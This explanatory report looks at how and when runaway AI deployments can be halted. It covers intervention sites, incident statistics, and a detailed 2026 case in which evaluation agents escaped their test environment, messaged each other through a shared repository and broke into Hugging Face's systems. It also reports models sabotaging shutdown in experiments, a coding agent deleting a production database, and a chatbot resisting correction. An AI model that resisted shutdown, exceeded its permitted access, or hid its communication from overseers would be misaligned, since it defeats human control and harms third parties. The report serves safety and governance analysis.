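# Opportunities to halt a runaway AI deployment: how often they arise and who controls them

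## What has to be stopped, and who controls each part of it?

An AI deployment is a trained model in use, whether it is answering customers, writing software, moving money or running unseen inside another product. Halting a deployment means ending its operation, not just patching the model later or fining its maker. Two events in the summer of 2026 made halting a practical matter. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose own defences stopped them. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that neither stop relied on a dedicated AI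 law. The government used export controls for the first, and Hugging Face's security team carried out the second.

Proposals for an AI "kill switch" multiplied in the months that followed. But the most capable systems run across many computers, and as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) put it, "There's no single plug to pull." A large system depends on electricity, rented computers, chips, software accounts, permits and staff, which different people and organizations control. Any of these that someone could withdraw to halt the system is a lever, and the person or body able to withdraw it is the lever's holder. The holder may not be the one with legal authority to order the halt.

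### The parts of a running system

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and the company that trained it is the developer. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto servers with specialised processors and runs it, which engineers call inference. The organisation that puts the model to use is the deployer. This is sometimes the developer and often a customer who pays to send the model requests over the internet.

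A simple chatbot needs little more than this. An agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, also needs a program that passes the goal to the model, reads the output, carries out any requested action, returns the result to the model and repeats the process. The program also holds the credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that open email accounts, databases and payment services. Perez rightly emphasizes this division between the model and the program. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request, which a program with access to the account then executes.

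The program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever text the model produces. Telling the model to stop is far less dependable. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those trials used contrived dilemmas, and a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios found a shutdown resistance rate of roughly 16%. The opposite fault also occurs in real deployments, where one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a stop depends on the model's cooperation, the model may refuse it or an impostor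 may trigger it, so a reliable stop has to sit where the agent cannot alter it.

The software runs on physical infrastructure, which includes processors, the buildings that house them, network links and power. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Factories and robots matter for a hypothetical system that must maintain itself without human help. People still maintain the systems deployed in 2026, so the means of stopping them that are worth examining are mostly in data centres, networks, power and software.

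### Loss of control, misuse and ordinary failure

A runaway deployment is an AI system in operation whose operator no longer adequately controls its harmful behaviour. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the US research institute RAND, similarly defines "loss of control" as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

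Other bodies define loss of control more strictly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the field has not settled on a definition and uses the strict one because his subject is catastrophe. He then divides recoverable cases into adversarial ones, where a system works against the people trying to restrain it, and accidental ones, such as many agents interacting faster than anyone can supervise.

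The strict wording is awkward for a study of halts because it excludes any incident that somebody can end easily. The study would begin only after the easy methods of stopping the AI had failed. RAND's wording includes the earlier stage, when one of those methods might still work.

Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person directs the system towards harm and the system complies. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classes misuse and attacks on AI systems as intentional harm, and AI failures and failures of human oversight as unintentional harm. Ordinary failure and loss of control are harder to tell apart, and the international report, as summarised by the sustainable-development institute IISD, classes both as malfunctions. They differ in whether the operator is still in control afterwards. If a shop's chatbot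 invents a returns policy and the shop corrects it that afternoon, the system has failed but the shop is still in control.

How the Hugging Face intrusion is classified depends on the definition used. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, states, "No human directed this intrusion." That rules out misuse. The intrusion fits RAND's description because OpenAI's oversight had plainly failed to constrain its agents, but it fits the strict definition poorly because Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out.

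### Six sites of intervention

Perez identifies six sites where someone could halt a running agent. The table shows what a halt at each site would do and what it would leave running.

| Site | What a halt achieves | What keeps running | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It generates no further output | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out | Developer |
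| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool | The program, which may retry, substitute another tool or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program stops | The model, for everyone else who calls it; the program itself, if someone starts it again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program, with tool calls already issued | Developer |
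| The processors | The system loses access to computing hardware | Chips already in place, because export controls govern buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The local equipment goes off | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

The third column lists a gap in every row, which is the table's main lesson. The fourth column shows why these gaps are hard to close: the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the deployment. Perez adds that even at one site, the permissions needed for a lasting halt may belong to different parties, so that none of them could carry it out alone.

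He says himself that the list is incomplete. The July incident exposed another site, a shared repository of software components that OpenAI's agents were only supposed to read but used to send each other messages. Closing it would have cut the agents off from one another but left each of them running. The table also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model runs where its developer can reach it, which is no longer true once somebody else has a copy of the weights. The second is that cutting mains power takes effect at once, but data centres keep backup power.

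The choice is finer than the six rows suggest. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a CSET briefing for policymakers, describes a similar stack of "intervention levels" from hardware up to software, and stresses that each level offers both surgical and blunt actions. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Commercial products already offer such gradations. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and which blocks the credentials the agent needs.

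Each level also has what Feldgoise and colleagues call an intervention owner, the party with technical control over the switch. That party may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology, and may have no dealings with the people affected. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a smaller hosting firm, in May 2026. At the worst point, every application that Railway's customers ran was unreachable, including those on other companies' machines.

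To use a narrow shutdown mechanism, whoever controls it must know which account, key or chip is involved. Feldgoise and colleagues would have officials establish, before ordering a shutdown, where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive mechanism that will end it, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify the result. Officials may get these answers quickly if an abuser is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, but they may never get them if an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing. They would then have to combine broader cuts, which require more people to coordinate and hurt more bystanders.

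### One agent and the firms behind it

Suppose a travel company has an AI agent that handles cancellations. It reads customers' emails, issues refunds and writes back to confirm. The agent's model is owned by a developer and runs on that developer's servers, the agent's program runs on a machine rented from a cloud firm, and the refunds go through a payment company. One evening the agent starts refunding trips that nobody cancelled and telling the travellers that their bookings are void.

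The developer can block the travel company's account. The model then produces nothing more for that customer, but if its last output was a list of two hundred refunds to issue, the program still has the list and keeps submitting them. If the company's engineers set up another developer's model as a fallback, the program switches to it and the whole operation continues. Shutting down the model's servers altogether would not stop the listed refunds either, and would cut off every other customer.

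If the cloud firm switches off the rented machine, the program stops and any part of the list it had not yet sent is lost. Refunds already submitted to the payment company still go through on schedule. An automatic restart rule, or an engineer who thinks the machine has crashed, can restart the program on another server within minutes.

The payment company can revoke the agent's key. This prevents further loss of money by that route, and that loss is the harm the travel company most wants to prevent. The agent can still read mail and send false cancellations, and it may start issuing vouchers if it has the means.

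Control is less precise at the lower layers. The chip maker has nothing useful to withdraw that evening because the processors are already installed. Cutting power to the cloud firm's building would stop the program, but it would also stop the work of unrelated tenants and might destroy the records showing which refunds were false. The model runs in another building and would keep serving its other customers.

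The travel company is in the best position to halt the agent because it can stop the program and withdraw all the credentials together, provided someone is awake to do it. But even a perfect halt leaves the refunds paid, the emails read and the booking records changed. Perez uses the term "blind spot of stop" for effects that an agent has already produced outside its own execution environment, which no interruption at any site can undo. Getting the money back is a separate task, mostly for the payment company and the banks.

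A real case from April 2026 had nearly the same structure. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and stored its data with Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that a single call to Railway's interface deleted the data and that the outage lasted thirty hours. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the agent had found an access token stored on the user's machine, that the token carried rights over the entire account, and that Railway's interface accepted the request as it would any authenticated one.

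Nobody at Anthropic, Cursor or Railway could have intervened in nine seconds, so the outcome depended on how Railway's system was designed. A token limited to one project, which Railway already offered, would have given the agent access to less. Deletions through Railway's dashboard could already be reversed for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and then added the same 48-hour delay to the API. The change doesn't stop an agent, but it gives people two days to undo a deletion.

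### Five tests of an opportunity

There are many ways to halt a system, but most of them would be useless at any given time. A chance to halt a system is real only if it passes all five of these tests.

1. It comes before the harm is done. The relevant quantity is the time to stop, which runs from the first harmful act to the halt and adds together detection, tracing, decision and execution. OpenAI's revised emergency procedure, as Axios describes it, has responders pause a suspicious agent unless they identify a false alarm within thirty minutes. That could be ample for an intrusion that builds up over a day or more. PocketOS would have lost its database about two hundred times over. Where harm accumulates, as with the refunds, a late halt still saves the remainder.

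2. The holder knows of the problem. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, by Perez's account. Until then the firm that ran the agents did not know that the intrusion was its own. Slow drift is harder still to catch, because an assistant can leave its assigned task by a series of steps each of which looks reasonable.

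3. The holder is able and permitted to act. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child can see the danger and has no means of stopping it. A regulator may be in the reverse position, with legal authority over a system and no technical access to it.

4. The halt reaches the system. A lever can work exactly as designed and leave the activity running on another server, through another tool or in another country. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND interviewed by Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers a local cut-off technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible. Defenders also have to know where the system is running before any local measure can touch it.

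5. The cost is one the holder would bear. Vermeer doubts that firms would use a kill switch even where building one is easy, since shutting down carries competitive and operational costs. Aviation gives some idea of how strong the pull to carry on can be. Pilots on an unstable approach are supposed to break off the landing and go around, and they have the controls, the authority and their own lives at stake. About 3% of such approaches end that way, in figures that Perez takes from the Flight Safety Foundation.

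The tests also conflict. A holder who waits for proof is less likely to act on an expensive false alarm, but uses up the time in which a halt would have helped. In the travel company's case, the payment company could refuse the refunds within seconds and at little cost to itself, but each refund arrives with a valid key and looks ordinary until somebody telephones.

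## How often do chances to stop arise, and how often are they taken?

Scheduled opportunities to halt a system arise at set times, such as when an invoice falls due, a permit expires or a customer places its next order for chips, so the schedule determines how often they arise during an incident. Standing opportunities are available at any time to a holder who knows of the problem, such as an engineer who can revoke a key on a Sunday night, but they are useful only if the holder can act faster than the harm spreads.

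### The odds that a date falls in time

Suppose a scheduled opportunity to halt a deployment recurs every T days, and an incident lasting D days begins at a random moment. The wait for the next opportunity is then equally likely to be any length from zero to T. The opportunity arrives during the incident if that wait is shorter than D, which has probability D/T, or 1 if D exceeds T.

The table shows this for incidents lasting 4.5 days and 90 days. The shorter length is how long the agents' campaign against Hugging Face lasted, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

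| Scheduled opportunity | Average wait from a random start | Chance during a 4.5-day incident | Chance during a 90-day incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly invoice | 15 days | 15% | Certain |
| Yearly order | 6 months | 1.2% | 25% |
| Five-year permit | 2.5 years | 0.25% | 5% |

These odds cover only whether the date arrives in time. The supplier who sends the invoice must also know by then that something is wrong. If the supplier learns of the problem after d days, only D − d days of the incident remain useful, and the chance falls to (D − d)/T. For a yearly order, if the supplier learns of a 90-day incident on day 60, the chance is 8% instead of 25%. When a date does fall within an incident shorter than T, on average half of the incident is already over.

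The length of an incident is hard to measure. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported that the agents spent only about two and a half days of their campaign inside Hugging Face's systems. The monthly invoice has an 8% chance of arriving in that time. Hugging Face also shortened both the campaign and the time inside by cutting the agents off. The formula should use the time the harm would have lasted without the lever in question, and nobody knows that for an incident that somebody stopped by other means.

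Assuming that incidents start at random times probably overstates how often the renewal of a permit or long contract offers a chance to stop one. Permits and long contracts often begin when a system goes into service, so if trouble tends to follow a launch, it starts when the next renewal is furthest away. An incident that began in the first six months of a five-year permit would have to last more than four and a half years to still be under way at the renewal.

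Having many suppliers helps somewhat. Ten monthly invoices with unrelated due dates give an 80% chance that at least one falls within a 4.5-day incident, while ten yearly orders give only 12%. But each invoice or order is a chance to stop the system only if that supplier could halt it alone and had heard of the problem. Whether a scheduled opportunity arises during an incident that lasts days is mostly luck. Such opportunities are more useful against harms that build up over months or years.

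### Racing the harm

Someone with a standing opportunity to stop an agent can act at any time, so the limit is how long stopping it takes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) states that, for a monitored agent, the average delay before detection plus the time needed to react must be shorter than the time the agent takes to drift out of its safe range. That range might limit a coding agent's access rights and how often it performs destructive operations, or a trading agent's exposure and borrowing. Because the condition uses an average delay, an operator who meets it can still be too slow to stop an unusually fast incident. An agent can also leave the safe range through ordinary fluctuation while behaving as intended, which a monitor built to detect misbehaviour would miss.

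When a monitor checks only at intervals, the opportunity to stop is scheduled rather than standing, though T, the time between checks, is small. An hourly check would have had a 0.25% chance of falling within the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database. A five-year permit has the same chance of coming up for renewal during a 4.5-day incident.

Automatic monitors can do much better than that. Perez cites one, by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori, that detected 94.7% of violations with an average of 3.7 steps' warning. If each step takes a few seconds, a program has time to stop the agent, but a person would barely have time to open the alert. Cleaning up takes longer, even for software. *AIR* (2026), a study of automated incident response in AI agents, found that deciding whether an incident had occurred took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while containing it and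 restoring the environment typically took about as long as the run.

Slower harms leave people hours or days to act. In July's intrusion, the agents became administrators of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

People may fail to stop a machine even when the danger is visible, the stop button works and they have plenty of time. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at Davis station, near Boston, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

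### 1,213 incidents and 241 halts

To see how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative compiles it mainly from news reports. His copy, from May 2026, held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the database's summary and up to eight news reports, and neither saw the other's answers.

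The models first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm. This removed 187 incidents where AI was incidental and left 1,213. For each remaining incident, the models recorded what halted the system, if anything, and whether a halt would have been feasible. Where their answers differed, Perez either decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered before settling the disagreements. He resolved any remaining disputes against his own hypothesis that halts are rare.

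In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing halted the system. Apologies, later patches and lawsuits did not count as halts. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the other 241 incidents, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms and cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Technical cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing in the data to a kill switch, halted it in the remaining 32.

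Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, is one of the 76. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court stopped facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Perez has no separate category for halts at a renewal date, but all the halts he describes followed an event or a lawsuit. Even with Pony.ai's permit, the regulator could act at any time without waiting for a renewal date.

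It is not always clear why Perez's coding counts some withdrawals as halts and not others. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but this is not coded as a halt because the harm was already complete. Uber's suspension of self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, is coded as a halt. In both cases someone withdrew machines that might have hurt other people. Treating the two alike would change the count, but Perez's main robustness check does not measure the difference, because it only reassigns cases on which his coders disagreed.

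*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough outside check on the 20%. It used a language model to classify the responses reported in 9,705 entries from three incident databases, including the one Perez used. Depending on the database, between 19.5% and 25.2% of the entries with a classified response mention some restriction or withdrawal of the system. Including the entries with no reported response lowers the share to between 14% and 18%.

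Their category is broader than halts. It includes announced plans, limits on single features, and OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind users to take breaks, so it overcounts halts. But each entry also relies on only the first news article that the database linked, which misses any shutdown that came later. Because these errors partly offset each other, the closeness to 20% may be partly luck. Still, neither dataset gives much support to the view that halting is the normal response to a reported AI harm.

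### Why the other 972 carried on

In 340 of the 972 unhalted incidents, somebody had a usable way to halt the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a halt was possible, but the necessary legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. The coding marks no case as impossible to halt.

The count of zero impossible halts is less encouraging than it sounds, because a halt that needed technology nobody had yet built is coded as possible, with the technology marked as missing. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky, and the driver died. A cut-off that detected the danger might have saved him, but none existed, so for the people involved a halt was as good as impossible.

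Missing authority is also an unclear category. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, influenced bail and sentencing in parts of the United States for years while critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Any contract renewal would have come up in that time, so the obstacle was not a lack of scheduled chances to stop. Perez classifies the case as missing authority because no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw the program. This fits his finding that only seven of forty AI governance instruments contain a binding stop requirement. But the agencies and courts that used COMPAS could presumably have stopped using it.

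He acknowledges that an operator may be able to switch off its own system while nobody has the power to make it do so, and that a coder can reasonably call that halt either unused or absent. His two coders disagreed about which label to use in 273 of the 972 incidents. In many of the 506 cases, there was probably a holder who could have acted, but nobody could order the holder to, so the figure should not be read as 506 systems that nobody was allowed to turn off.

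With the categories as they stand, somebody had a usable means of halting the system in 581 incidents, or 48% of the total. They used it in 241 of those (41%) and left it unused in the other 340. The 41% is a rough figure because the boundary between unused chances and missing authority is disputed. If more of the split cases belonged under missing authority, the share of chances taken would be higher.

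Perez also sorted the incidents by autonomy. His agentic category includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents, while assistive systems help a person decide. The table combines his counts, and the column of unused means is calculated from them by subtraction.

| Type of system | Incidents | Halted | Usable means, not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
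| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Authority is usually what is missing, but for agentic systems it was technology, in 30 of the 35 cases where a halt was possible but absent. Authority was also missing in only 20% of cases involving physical harm, against 92% for economic harm. Perez had not registered this breakdown in advance and reports it as exploratory. Of the 30 cases, 15 involve vehicles, eight involve robots and only six involve software agents, so the finding mostly describes machinery. A car about to hit someone needs a brake that recognises the danger within a second or two, whereas an operator can revoke the credentials of an agent working through somebody's email. The 30 in 35 figure is therefore a poor guide to what is missing for software agents.

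The halt rate rises with autonomy, from 18% to 23% to 32%, and the relationship holds when Perez controls for the type of harm. He leaves open whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that agentic systems more often come with a usable means of stopping them. For example, an operator can ground a fleet of robotaxis, but nobody can stop a deepfake that is already circulating. A usable means existed in 71% of the agentic incidents and 39% of the non-agentic ones, and where it existed, holders used it 45% of the time in both groups.

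The halt rate is rising, but in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody halted, there was a usable means of halting that went unused. The other 35 were not halted because the technology or the authority to do so was missing.

### How far to trust these numbers

The database records things that went wrong in public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that an incident is included only if somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure, the record reaches someone who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the report fits the database's scope. Dramatic, novel harms to vocal English-speaking victims meet these conditions most easily. When an engineer notices an agent misbehaving and quickly shuts it down, nobody has anything to report.

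This could distort the 80% badly. Suppose, for illustration, that people halt half of all AI incidents, and that a halted incident is a quarter as likely to reach the database as an unhalted one. Out of 1,000 incidents, if all 500 unhalted ones reach the database, 125 halted ones do too, and the database shows a halt rate of 20%. Perez replies, fairly, that the database includes near harms, so some successful halts should appear in it. But the database does not label near harms consistently, and nobody knows how many it holds or how many it lacks. The 20% is the halt rate among publicly reported incidents, and the rate among all incidents could be much higher.

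Even a recorded incident may not show whether anyone halted the system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, found that uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and technical details is unavoidable. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents have had an official response from the developer or deployer since the database's editors began tagging such responses in 2023. If a company switched something off and no reporter asked about it, the coders would not have seen the halt.

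The coding also introduces errors. The two models agreed on what halted the system in 80% of the retained incidents and on feasibility in 60%. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because most incidents have no halt. Two coders who each answered "no halt" at random four times in five would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for halts and 0.32 for feasibility. Perez points out that kappa is a strict measure when one answer dominates. People are not obviously better at this kind of work. When Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label a sample of 300 responses, they agreed with each other less than either agreed with the model.

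Agreement between two language models is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. One pair, a Google model and a Writer model, did so on 99.87% of such questions. The correlation was stronger among more accurate models, so using them as coders would not remove the problem.

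Perez looked for shared mistakes by re-examining 24 incidents that both models had coded the same way, and he changed the coding in five. He had picked mostly hard and high-stakes cases, so this does not mean that a fifth of the whole dataset is wrong. The main result, that 80% of incidents had no halt, holds up well against the disagreements he could test. The figure is 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, without any later ruling, and about 86% overall if the contested cases are settled the other way. Neither check can detect an error that both models made.

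The finding that law is the usual gap is much more fragile, because one coding rule directly affects it. Coders had instructions to treat AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a case of missing legal authority, because victims mainly lack a duty on platforms to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. But according to the coding instrument, nobody can yet screen such content reliably before it spreads, which is an equally good reason to call the gap technical.

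Perez tested the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement between the coders. The legal share fell from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on which category those cases moved to. This test understates how much the rule matters, because the coders also applied it on their own. Both gave it as a reason in 249 of the 506 legal cases. The legal share drops to 67% if those 249 are excluded and to 41% if they are all counted as technical. The data support the claim that missing authority is a common obstacle, but whether it is the main one depends largely on how one classifies deepfakes.

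### What the 80% says about frontier models

The companies that build the most capable general models appear in the incident record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, and links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X follow OpenAI among the companies outside the paper's sample. These rankings partly reflect visibility, since incident databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies. The main count also leaves out developers whose models ran inside someone else's product.

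Most of the incidents Perez coded, though, do not resemble a runaway deployment. Nearly three quarters involve non-agentic systems, and the typical harms are deepfakes, defamation, biased classification and misinformation. When a chatbot falsely tells a user that a real person committed murder, its developer may fix the answer or face a complaint, but it leaves the model running for everyone else. Few people would want the developer to shut the model down, yet each such case counts as one of the 972. The 80% therefore doesn't measure the share of dangerous deployments that people tried and failed to stop, or the chance that a developer would leave a dangerous model running.

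The record offers some evidence that companies tend to keep a product running after a visible harm, and that those with a usable way to halt it leave it unused more often than not. Frontier developers also have customers, and nothing in the data suggests that they are an exception. But most of those who could have halted a product faced a harm that was limited or already over. They may have judged, sometimes correctly, that halting it would do more harm than good. Someone watching an agent break into another company's servers would face a very different choice.

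Perez found only two cases in 1,213 in which the system itself resisted. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political fixation into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. His copy of the database predates the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the July intrusion, both of which ended in a halt.

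The 120 agentic incidents are the closest match to the systems in question, and 38 of them ended in a halt. Sampling error alone puts the true rate anywhere from about 24% to 40%, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in coding the incidents or for unreported cases. Physical harm was involved in 81 of the 120, so only 39 cover all other kinds of harm.

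## Can the developer stop its own model, and does it?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it more directly than anyone else, because every program that uses the model depends on those servers for its answers. But OpenAI left its cybersecurity evaluations running for eight and a half days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face. It could have stopped them at any time, but by its own account nobody at the company knew that its agents were responsible.

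### What a developer can do at once

The developer's broadest measure is to stop inference for every user. It can instead revoke the keys that one program uses to reach the model, or suspend the account of the customer behind that program. If the trouble began with a new version, the developer can also roll back by loading an older model's weights and having that model answer requests. A rollback is usually less disruptive than a shutdown because customers keep a working service. But the customer's program keeps its goal, credentials and unfinished tasks, so the older model may continue the same work.

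These measures work only where the developer knows its model is running. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a shutdown that took ten days from the first alert. Responders began stopping the evaluation on 19 July. Early on 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that every job using that family of research models was off, and they had locked down the weights. On 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, that was still handling a little traffic. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the main model, so a widely used one could be harder to track down.

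### When developers decide, and who decides

Developers can plan to review a model when a training run yields a new checkpoint, when staff are about to start using the model in their own work, and before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a similar order, from research to internal and then external deployment. These opportunities are scheduled, but the developer sets the dates and can add more, which it can't do with a permit renewal. Someone usually has to approve the next step, so the model stays off if nobody acts. Once a job is running, it continues unless someone stops it, and the main prompt to consider doing so is a monitoring alert.

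A model can do harm during training, long before anyone releases it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, often working as an agent with tools and its own computer. Ending such a run therefore halts a working system as well as delaying a product.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, assesses what frontier models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, and advises the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. But when an alert in June offered a chance to stop the evaluation, the on-call response staff advised letting it run. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause a job, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear before. In August, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's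 *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups.

Anthropic divides formal power differently. Under the structure in its October 2026 filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Who may stop a running job overnight depends instead on the company's incident procedures and on whoever is on call.

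### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment and turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
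|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn how serious this was |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents and saw that they were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
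| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of a shared software repository | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know | Hugging Face responded to an intruder it could not identify, and disclosed the breach on 16 July |
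| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the breach | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI found matched ones that Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running |

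The 27 June alert was the clearest chance to stop the agents. The on-call responders had established that the agents were communicating and using the repository as a route into other parts of the network. Their advice to carry on is easier to understand because the agents had been told to hack. Such agents will probe networks, so the responders had to distinguish an attack on OpenAI from one that belonged to the exercise. Still, nobody had given the agents the route through the repository or permission to talk to each other.

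A week later the agents' heavy use of the repository knocked it out of service, and OpenAI did interrupt the evaluations. The team fixed only the repository, removing shared credentials, blocking vulnerable routes and limiting agents' requests. Rebuilding it accidentally wiped the message board. Agents were on the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the outage did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication, although one of the company's teams had seen it in May. The 27 June responders had seen it too. With that knowledge, the leaders might have asked why the agents were attacking the repository before letting them back in.

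Stopping in May would probably have done more good than stopping in July. The research model behind most of the intrusion was trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs that contributed to that model. By July the model had practised the behaviour, so ending a single evaluation would not have removed the tendency.

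Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join it, and a few interfered with the others, but about 700 still took part. Those that refused could do little more than withhold their own work, which is another reason not to rely on a model's good behaviour to stop a group.

### How long the halt took

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a second account of the week of the intrusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for the independent evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They found that the main message board started on the evening of 8 July, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and activity fell sharply towards the end of 13 July. These dates are consistent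 with OpenAI's.

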